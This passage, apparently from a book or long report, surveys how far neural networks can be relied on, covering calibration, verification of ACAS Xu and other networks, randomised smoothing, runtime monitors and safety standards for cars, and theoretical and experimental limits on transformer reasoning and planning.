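Suppose a network classifies 1,000 clear photographs. It gives 95 per cent confidence to 800 of its answers, and 760 of those (95 per cent) are right. It gives 60 per cent confidence to the other 200, and 100 of those (50 per cent) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 10 percentage points. Their average, weighted by the number of answers, is called the expected calibration error, and here it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 points.

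On 1,000 foggy photographs, the network gives 600 answers with 95 per cent confidence, but only 480 of them (80 per cent) are right. It gives the other 400 with 60 per cent confidence, and 160 of them (40 per cent) are right. The calibration error is now 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 17 points. A car that acts only on answers with at least 90 per cent confidence will sensibly act on fewer answers in fog, but 20 per cent of the answers it acts on will be wrong, compared with 5 per cent in clear weather.

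A perfectly calibrated network can still fail systematically in ways that can't be detected from its confidence scores. Marcus's copying network, which was 99.9 per cent accurate, would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer 99.9 per cent confidence, but its confidence would be just as high on the odd numbers, where it failed.

Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the deep networks then in use were often overconfident, and that a simple adjustment using a single number corrected most of this on familiar data. Two years later, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods on altered images and other unfamiliar data. Calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, generally got worse as the data moved further from the training examples, and the simple adjustment did not work well on such data. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks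 helped more. In 2021, Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that some newer designs were both more accurate and better calibrated, including on altered images, so deep learning does not have to produce overconfident networks.

Another approach is out-of-distribution detection, which gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is and raises an alarm above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms. Detectors can usually separate photographs of animals from pictures of textures easily, for example, but are much worse at flagging an unfamiliar animal that closely resembles one in the training set.

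On the road, a detector has to find the unfamiliar object within a mostly familiar scene. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark from 2021, uses photographs of roads with unexpected things on them, such as animals, and tests whether detectors can mark the exact pixels each one covers. The network's ordinary confidence did not reliably reveal these objects. Later detectors did much better, often after training on extra examples of objects that don't belong in street scenes. There is still some doubt about whether they would detect objects that resemble neither the street scenes nor the extra examples.

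False alarms are a serious problem because most driving is routine. Suppose a car checks ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one in 10,000 contains something unfamiliar. A detector that catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour and three or four correct ones. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable. Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking because of a similar concern about false alarms.

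### From test images to a moving car

None of these tests measures how often a car will encounter the difficult images. ImageNet-C gives its 15 kinds of corruption equal weight, although a car in Phoenix rarely drives in snow. If a network makes errors on 2 per cent of images in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog, its overall error rate is 2.2 per cent when fog is present 1 per cent of the time and 5.6 per cent when it is present 20 per cent of the time. Driving records can show how often each kind of weather occurs. They are less useful for rare objects and no use for predicting deliberate attacks, which depend on what people choose to do.

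The tests also count all mistakes equally. Confusing two breeds of dog lowers a network's ImageNet score as much as confusing a dog with a lorry, even though a dog's breed makes no difference to whether a car should brake.

A car may have other sensors that catch a camera network's mistake. For example, changing the colours of a few pixels doesn't affect a lidar's distance measurements. But heavy snow can interfere with cameras and lidar at the same time, so a developer can't multiply their separate failure rates to estimate how often both fail.

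Tracking an object over time may also help, since a car sees it in many successive images. If a network misses an object in 10 per cent of images and each miss is independent, the chance of missing it ten times in a row is one in ten billion. But if the network always fails on one kind of object in ten and recognises the rest, the chance of missing an object ten times in a row is still 10 per cent. A test on separate photographs would show the same 10 per cent miss rate in both cases. To tell them apart, developers have to test on continuous recordings with the tracking software running.

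## Mathematical guarantees and safeguards for neural networks

A network that has withstood every attack tried so far may still fail against a new one. Formal verification can rule out failure for every input in a stated range, so it meets the strictest of the three meanings of "rely on". A verifier calculates limits on what the network can output across that range, rather than running it on one input at a time.

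### A proof for a network with two hidden units

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or 0 if it is not, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 2, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Over this range, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1. Combining the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂ gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because those two values can't occur together. h₁ = 2 requires x = 2, while h₂ = 0 requires x to be at most 1.

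Splitting the input range gives tighter bounds:

| x | h₁ | h₂ | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |

No bound exceeds 1.5, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of x.

The engineer could also work through the cases in which each unit is on or off. The second unit is off up to x = 1, so y = x there, and on above 1, where y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. These two straight lines meet at x = 1, where y reaches its exact maximum of 1. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Practical verifiers use bounds to eliminate most combinations, and split a unit into its on and off cases only where the bounds are too loose.

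### Proofs about aircraft collision avoidance

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a 2-gigabyte table, which its developers replaced with 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

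Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, that many independent trials without a failure would show a failure rate below one in 500,000, but some inputs could still produce the wrong advice. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, searched for inputs that would violate ten stated properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time to reach the answers |
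|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
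| If the other aircraft is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The last violation was a real inconsistency with the original table, which simulations had also revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of the second property were acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. So experts had written a requirement they did not want, even for a system whose inputs were five physical measurements.

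Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input, for a distance δ, if its answer stays the same whenever each number in the input changes by at most δ. At one of the five points they tested, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the network's advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could do so.

None of these proofs shows that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. That would also require a proof about how both aircraft move, and the sensor readings would have to be right.

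Verification has since become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three programs settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. They proved 139 properties and found violations of the other 47. Better hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

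### The size of network within reach

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between verifiers. Its main track grew from 16 sets of questions in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, to 24 in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in that track. Its results on four sets show how much the difficulty varies:

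| Networks | Adjustable numbers | Inputs covered by each property | Proved | Violated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of one photograph | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 to one small picture | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes to one photograph of a sign | 0 | 36 | 9 |
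| Safety checks for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in the allowed range | 6 | 6 | 0 |

VGG16 is more than twice as large as AlexNet, so verifiers can now handle some networks with over a hundred million adjustable numbers. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, and α,β-CROWN still left 77 of 200 questions unanswered. Transformers, the design behind most language models, use calculations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The α,β-CROWN team, which had proposed that set, had also made it harder by leaving out the questions that were easiest to verify.

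The traffic-sign result is the most discouraging one for driving, but the networks it covers are unusual because almost all of their connection strengths are limited to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy.

Proofs that cover every allowed state exist mainly for small controllers. For example, the verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions in one set about whether a controller keeps a small drone stable. These proofs apply to a simplified model of the drone's motion, which is itself a small neural network, so the real drone may move differently.

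Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, Ladner and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent for a network that classifies 57.2 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The best network on RobustBench is about 36 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images, and few developers would accept such a loss of accuracy in a car.

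Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer in the main track, and the fourth-placed program gave 94. ACT, another verifier, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties and received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. But the α,β-CROWN team had left out most pictures with known counterexamples, which makes a false proof hard to detect, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors in the main track, although its developers created it in two months using Claude Code. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that users need not trust the verifier.

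Language models are much harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts ten items long, and a verifier that can only observe a model's answers might have to try them all. ACAS Xu has infinitely many possible inputs, but verifiers can use the internal structure of its networks to bound their outputs for whole ranges of inputs at once. To do something similar for a language model, verifiers need a compact formal description of the relevant texts, and nobody has one for a category such as "all requests for medical advice".

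### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee for a network of any size, at the cost of a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If f is the original network, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

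Here ε is independent noise on every pixel value, and σ is its standard deviation. A slightly altered image produces almost the same range of noisy copies as the original, so the vote can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change is safe. If the winning class has a probability of at least p, and p is more than one half, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

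R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so users estimate it from a sample. If the network gives the same answer for 1,000 noisy copies, the rule of three puts p above 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, which gives R = 1.37. Even 100,000 matching answers would raise R only to about 2.0. Running the network that many times for each image would be a serious burden for a moving car.

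Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent accuracy on ImageNet for changes smaller than 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Such a change could shift a single value by almost half its range or, if spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a photograph, shift each by only a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that extended the certification to larger changes and other kinds of change, as well as negative results about the method.

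### No formal definition of a pedestrian

Verification and smoothing can show that small changes to a particular image won't change the network's answer from "pedestrian" to something else, but they can't show that the answer is right. A network that called everything a pedestrian would be perfectly robust. Certified accuracy counts only the labelled test images that a network classifies both correctly and robustly, so that network would score poorly. But the guarantee covers only those images and their close neighbours.

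Proving that a network detects every pedestrian would require an exact definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody has. A developer who had one could program the detector directly and would hardly need a network.

Physical changes, such as camera movements, are easier to define than objects, but verifiers can handle only tiny ones. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties covering camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is much less than a moving car's camera travels between two images.

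Researchers can partly avoid the problem by having another network draw the images. In another set, a generator is given a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and it draws a vehicle at that distance ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, which is at most 64 by 64 pixels. The requirement that the estimate be close to the given distance can be stated exactly, and α,β-CROWN proved it over small ranges in 8 of 21 cases and found violations in 12. The proofs cover only what the generator can draw, which may not include, for example, an overturned trailer.

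### Limiting the harm a network can do

Engineers can instead accept that the network will make mistakes and limit their effects. One common design adds a runtime monitor and a simple controller that engineers can verify. The monitor checks the system as it runs and hands control to the simple controller before the situation becomes unsafe.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and its simple controller can only brake, at 7 m/s². In the worst case, the network accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next check. The car then covers 2.0 metres and reaches 20.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 20.3²/(2 × 7) = 29.4 metres, so the monitor must switch to the simple controller when the clear distance falls below about 31.5 metres. This keeps the car from hitting the obstacle whatever the network does, provided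 that the brakes respond at once and the measured distance is right.

The distance measurement is the weak point, because even with lidar, software can confuse a solid object with spray. The fallback can also be dangerous. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over to the kerb, which is normally sensible after a crash.

Redundant sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. If two sensors each miss one obstacle in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both miss one in 100 million. If 1 per cent of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as heavy snow, both miss about one in a million, a hundred times as many. Two networks trained on similar images may share far more than 1 per cent of their mistakes.

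Developers can also restrict a system to conditions in which they have shown it works, known as its operational design domain. They then need a reliable way to detect when the system is about to leave those conditions.

A safety case puts all this into one written argument. It starts with a claim, for example that a robotaxi is acceptably safe on certain streets, and divides it into smaller claims with evidence for each. The evidence might include tests of the pedestrian detector, a proof about the monitor and records of sensor failures. If the argument depends on two sensors failing independently, a reviewer can see that assumption and ask for data.

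### What standards and regulators ask for

The car industry's main standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A network can miss a pedestrian without any such fault. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases. It requires developers to search for situations in which a system is dangerous without malfunctioning, reduce the risk from those they find, and show that those still unknown are rare enough.

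ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, controls on the data used to train and test it, and measures to keep it safe in operation. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020. It calls for a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. None of the three standards requires a mathematical proof that a network is correct.

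European aviation rules are at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposed rules cover AI systems that assist people and those that work in a team with people, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. Applicants would have to define the operating conditions for each trained component. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that EASA also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

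A separate EASA draft explores "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Both documents were still proposals when EASA (2026) presented its approach to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September.

### Whether safeguards concede the critics' point

A network's need for a monitor, extra sensors and a restricted set of roads seems to support the critics' view that nobody should rely on it. Engineers reply that aviation doesn't rely on any complex component alone. Airliners have several flight computers and two pilots, and collision-avoidance systems back up air traffic control.

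Aviation has not always followed this principle. On the Boeing 737 MAX, conventional software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Conventional software evidently needs safeguards too, so the need for them doesn't show that deep learning is unusable. Waymo's injury record is evidence that a system can be safer than human drivers without proof that its networks are correct.

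The comparison with aviation is still too favorable to neural networks in some respects. Developers of conventional aircraft software specify what each part must do and trace every requirement to code and tests. Nobody can trace "detect pedestrians" to particular connection strengths in a network. Developers have to estimate the network's failure rate by testing, and distribution shift can make that estimate wrong, along with any redundancy calculation based on it.

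A backup must also be able to do the job. A second flight computer can fly the aircraft, and a simple monitor can stop a car before it hits a large solid object. But no simple verified program recognises a school bus with its stop arm out, so a rule to stay stopped for one works only if a network or a remote worker has recognised the bus. In such cases, the system can't be much safer than its recognition allows, and only testing can show how accurate the recognition is.

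## What theory says about neural networks and logic

Because the rules of valid inference are exact, theorists can prove things about networks and logic that they can't prove about networks and driving. Their theorems address three different questions, and people often cite a theorem about one as if it settled another. The first is whether any setting of a network's connection strengths would carry out a correct reasoning procedure. The second is whether training would find that setting, and the third is whether the trained network would then follow the procedure without error every time. The first two can have different answers. In Marcus's copying network, some setting of the connections would have copied odd numbers, but training on even numbers did not find it.

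A small puzzle can illustrate all three. Suppose that A and B are true, and that there are three rules: if A and B, then C; if C, then D; if B and D, then E. A procedure called forward chaining can determine whether E follows. In each round, it takes the facts known so far and adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all among them. It stops when it reaches E or a round adds nothing new. Here the first round adds C, the second D and the third E. The rounds have to happen in order because the rule for E can't apply until D is known. Logicians call rules of this form Horn clauses. An ordinary program solves such puzzles quickly and without error.

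### Answering at once

Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens to each token's list, and a small network then processes each list separately. A layer processes all tokens at the same time, which makes training on huge amounts of text practical. After the last layer, the transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token.

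The fixed number of layers limits how many steps a transformer can carry out in sequence before it answers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer that answers straight after reading its input can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers, where each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on and the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length.

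If-then puzzles are among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of the input length. If TC⁰ circuits could solve all if-then puzzles, they could solve everything in P. Most complexity theorists believe TC⁰ circuits can't do this, but nobody has proved it. If the theorists are right, every transformer that answers at once will get some if-then puzzles wrong, however well its developers train it.

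*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar limit for checking whether a string of symbols obeys a grammar. The limit holds for any fixed number of layers, even if the network's width grows as a power of the string's length. The proof rests on the stronger assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

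Merrill and Sabharwal also assumed that the precision of the numbers inside the network, measured in bits, grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This is a mild assumption, because real transformers use a fixed number of bits, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) showed that the limit holds even at far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. A more important caveat is that the limit applies only to inputs above some length, which the theorem doesn't give.

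*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of BERT, an early transformer from Google, with connection strengths chosen by hand. The first layer reads the puzzle, and each later layer does one round of forward chaining. With n layers, this version can solve every puzzle in the paper's collection that needs up to n − 2 rounds, so five layers are enough for the puzzle about E. With BERT's standard 12 layers, it solved all puzzles of up to ten rounds.

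Some puzzles need fewer layers than rounds. If every rule has a single condition, a layer can merge "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C". Each further layer doubles the length of the chains the network can cover, so ten layers could handle a chain of 1,024 rules. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) explains that this stops working when rules have several conditions, because the number of merged rules can grow exponentially.

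### Writing down intermediate steps

A language model that writes a chain of thought reads its earlier words before it produces each new one. In the puzzle, it can write "C", which every layer can then use. It then writes "D", and then "E". Each new word requires only one round of forward chaining, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the proof.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for different numbers of written steps:

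| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L, the class that programs can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | At least everything a finite-state machine can do, including some of the hardest problems in NC¹ |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

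A finite-state machine reads symbols one at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. For the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one step for each of the machine's steps. Conversely, an ordinary program can reproduce a transformer's t written steps in roughly t² + n² time. Transformers whose number of written steps grows as a power of n can therefore solve exactly the problems in P, which include all if-then puzzles.

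The construction slightly changes the standard design and uses an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the positions it selects and ignores the rest. The precision it needs also grows with the logarithm of the whole text's length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues that needs only finite precision. They showed that writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve inherently sequential problems that would otherwise take more and more layers.

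Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a number of steps that grows as some power of the input length n would probably be too many to run in practice. If-then puzzles need fewer steps, since a chain of thought never has to list more facts than the puzzle mentions, but those steps still take time. In their earlier paper, they traced the limit on immediate answers to the parallel design that makes transformers practical to train, and suggested that this limit might be an inherent weakness of scaling. Writing out steps avoids the limit by giving up some of that parallelism, because the model produces its words one after another.

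The claim that transformers provably cannot reason is therefore wrong about models that write out their steps, as reasoning models routinely do. Some problems remain too hard even for these models. For example, most theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true. If they are right, this limit applies to every computer, and presumably to people too.

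*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, confirms that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if they are allowed unlimited written steps. This supports the claim that transformers can compute anything, but it doesn't show much about their reliability. The proofs use connection strengths chosen by hand and don't establish whether training would find them. A laptop is also universal in almost the same sense, and it can still run incorrect programs.

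### What training found

Zhang and colleagues built a version of BERT that performed forward chaining, which showed that BERT could represent the procedure. They then trained BERT on examples to see whether it would learn such a procedure. Their puzzles had 5 to 30 statements, up to 120 rules and a reasoning depth of up to six steps. The statements were adjectives such as "happy", whose meanings didn't affect the answers.

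They generated the puzzles in two ways. The rules-first method drew facts and rules at random and then worked out whether the query followed. The answers-first method decided which statements were true and then drew rules consistent with that. Either method could produce any puzzle in the collection, but with different frequencies. BERT's accuracy depended heavily on which one the researchers had used (figures in per cent):

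| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

Forward chaining works equally well on all of these puzzles, so BERT must have learned something else, which included counting rules. An extra rule can create a proof but never destroy one, so a query is more likely to follow when there are more rules. In the rules-first puzzles, 49.9 per cent of queries followed when there were 38 rules and 92.7 per cent when there were 80. A network that predicts a proof whenever there are many rules will do well on such puzzles, but will be wrong when there are 80 rules and no proof.

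To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues balanced the training puzzles so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, at least up to 80 rules. BERT's accuracy on six-step answers-first puzzles rose only from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent, so counting rules was just one of its shortcuts.

Removing several shortcuts together requires generating many more puzzles. If a share p of a group of puzzles has the answer yes, researchers who discard puzzles until the answers are balanced need to generate 0.5/(1 − p) times as many to end up with the same number. Among rules-first puzzles with 15 facts, p is 90.8 per cent, so they need about five times as many. Among those whose average rule length also falls within a narrow range, p is 97.5 per cent and the factor is 20. Among those that also have exactly 58 rules, p is 99.1 per cent and the factor is 56. Zhang and colleagues concluded that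 nobody could find and remove all such shortcuts.

This result supports the critics, but it doesn't quite fit Marcus's view that networks fail outside the range of their training examples. The test puzzles came from the same collection as the training puzzles and differed only in how often each appeared. The result also casts doubt on the hope that broader data will be enough, because training on both kinds of puzzle did not prepare BERT for a slightly different third kind. However, BERT dates from 2018, is tiny by current standards and had to answer immediately.

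### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Vompa and Tammet gave the same kinds of puzzle to newer language models with about 30 billion adjustable numbers. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored above 90 per cent on both rules-first and answers-first puzzles of up to six steps when it wrote out its steps, without special training on either kind. BERT did much worse on unfamiliar puzzles. But the instructions for the newer models described forward chaining and included an example of a step, so the test showed that Qwen 3 could follow the procedure, not that it could come up with it on its own.

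When the models had to answer at once, their accuracy on answers-first puzzles of two or more steps dropped to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The theorem about TC⁰ doesn't explain this, because a model with dozens of layers has more than enough layers for two rounds of forward chaining. Ordinary training had apparently not taught the models to do forward chaining without writing out the steps.

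Vompa and Tammet also trained small transformers to see whether better training would help. To avoid discarding puzzles, they made small changes that reversed the answer but left the counts almost the same, such as removing a rule that the proof needed and adding a useless one. This cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02 in the rules-first puzzles. They also trained the transformers on immediate answers and written steps together.

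Even so, an eight-layer network trained on rules-first puzzles got only 62 per cent of six-step answers-first puzzles right when it answered immediately. With up to 128 layers, answering immediately became about as accurate as writing out the steps first on puzzles of up to six steps. Writing out the steps still worked better on puzzles of seven to twelve steps, which were longer than any in training. The trained networks therefore needed many times the eight layers that Zhang and colleagues' construction uses for six rounds, and Vompa and Tammet can't fully explain why.

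*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for a network that applied pairs of logical operations to binary numbers. It got 88 to 94 per cent right on pairs it had seen in training, but only 28.2 to 73.2 per cent on four pairs left out of training. It did worst on a pair that included an operation that discards the last binary digit. Several inputs then give the same result, so the network could fit the training examples without learning exactly what the operation does.

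When developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, they often reward only a correct final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies when such rewards lead to step-by-step reasoning. In the paper's task, a network receives a starting point and the links of two separate chains, in no particular order, and has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. This is an if-then puzzle in which every rule has one condition.

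An untrained or barely trained network sometimes moves forward along the chain, sometimes moves back and sometimes jumps to the other chain. If the end is far away, it will almost certainly jump at some point, and after that it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Getting slightly better at moving in the right direction then hardly changes how often it receives the reward, so training gets almost no signal. If the network starts close to the end, the same small improvement immediately makes the reward more frequent.

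Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that with enough of these easy examples, the network learns to follow the chain from any starting point, in time that grows with the square of the chain's length. Without easy examples, even a noticeable change in its behaviour takes exponentially long. The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer that must already have a slight bias toward moving forward, so reinforcement learning here strengthens a weak ability the network already has. Vompa and Tammet likewise observed that reinforcement learning mostly preserves what a model can already solve.

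An experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-3B agreed with the theory. The model had to find the value of a variable in a system of equations. After training only on the hardest problems, level 15, it solved 52.9 per cent of new problems at that level. Training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2 per cent. A mixture of levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6 per cent, even though none of those training problems were as hard as the test problems. This is good evidence against the strict claim that networks only do well near their training examples. However, the experiment covered only one narrow task, and training on very easy problems alone did not work.

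### Taking a valid step every time

A network that has found the right procedure can still make mistakes in carrying it out. BERT's design allows perfect performance, since the version that Zhang and colleagues set by hand was right every time. But the version they trained on rules-first puzzles was right 99.9 per cent of the time on new ones that needed no reasoning steps, only a check of whether the query was on the list of facts.

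The theorem on reinforcement learning has a similar gap. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that each step will be correct with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small but not zero. The training time in their theorem grows with 1/ε², so making errors ten times rarer could take a hundred times as long.

Part of the remaining error is random, because a transformer gives some probability to every token, including wrong ones, and language models often pick the next token at random from these probabilities. Developers can make the model always take the most probable token. This prevents random errors, but if that token is wrong, the model will repeat the mistake every time it gets that puzzle. Small errors also add up over a long proof, and a change of wording can cause new ones.

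In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) blame such errors on the goal of training. They argue that developers optimise average performance over a range of problems, whereas sound deduction requires a correct answer to every problem. They want researchers to pursue this stricter goal, which they call "exact learning", and argue that it is possible. Their diagnosis is plausible, since a high average can hide rare failures. However, examples alone can't guarantee exact learning, because a finite set of them always fits more than one rule, as the even numbers did for the copying network.

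For if-then puzzles, a user can get correct answers without a perfect network, because a simple program can check every line of a written proof. It can also check a claim that E does not follow, by confirming that no rule adds to the complete list of derived facts. If the user accepts only answers that pass, the network's mistakes waste time but don't produce false conclusions. This works only if the checker is given the right facts and rules. If a language model translated them from English and left out a condition, the checker would accept a valid proof about the wrong puzzle.

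## Tests that reword a problem and keep its logic

A system that reasons from a problem's logical form should do equally well when somebody changes the names or numbers in the problem or adds an irrelevant detail. If its success rate drops, it was relying partly on something other than that form.

Researchers have tested language models on reworded problems since about 2022, and the early models did badly. Changing the numbers in a problem now makes no clear difference to how well the strongest models do, and changing the names matters much less than it used to. Models that learned "A is B" still have trouble recalling that B is A, and models still use details that only look relevant.

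### Planning with renamed actions

Blocksworld is a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests, includes a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the usual terms with unrelated words. A very small problem looks like this in the two versions:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
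| Start | A and B are on the table with nothing on top of them, and the hand is empty | Planet A, planet B, province A, province B, harmony |
| Rule for the first action | To pick up a block, the hand must be empty and the block must be on the table with nothing on top | To attack an object, these must be true: harmony, planet object, province object |
| Goal | A is on B | A craves B |
| Plan | Pick up A, stack A on B | Attack A, overcome A from B |

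The instructions state what every action requires and what it changes, so both versions contain everything a solver needs.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models 600 problems with three to five blocks. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6 per cent of the ordinary problems and 0.8 per cent of the disguised ones. Claude 3 Opus fell from 59.3 per cent to zero. GPT-4 solved 35 per cent of the ordinary problems, and telling it what each strange word stood for raised its score on the disguised ones only to 10 per cent. A person with that dictionary would translate the problem back, so this is strong evidence that those models did not plan from the problem's logical structure.

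OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of those reworded with strange words. When random strings replaced the strange words, it solved 37.3 per cent, while earlier models had solved none.

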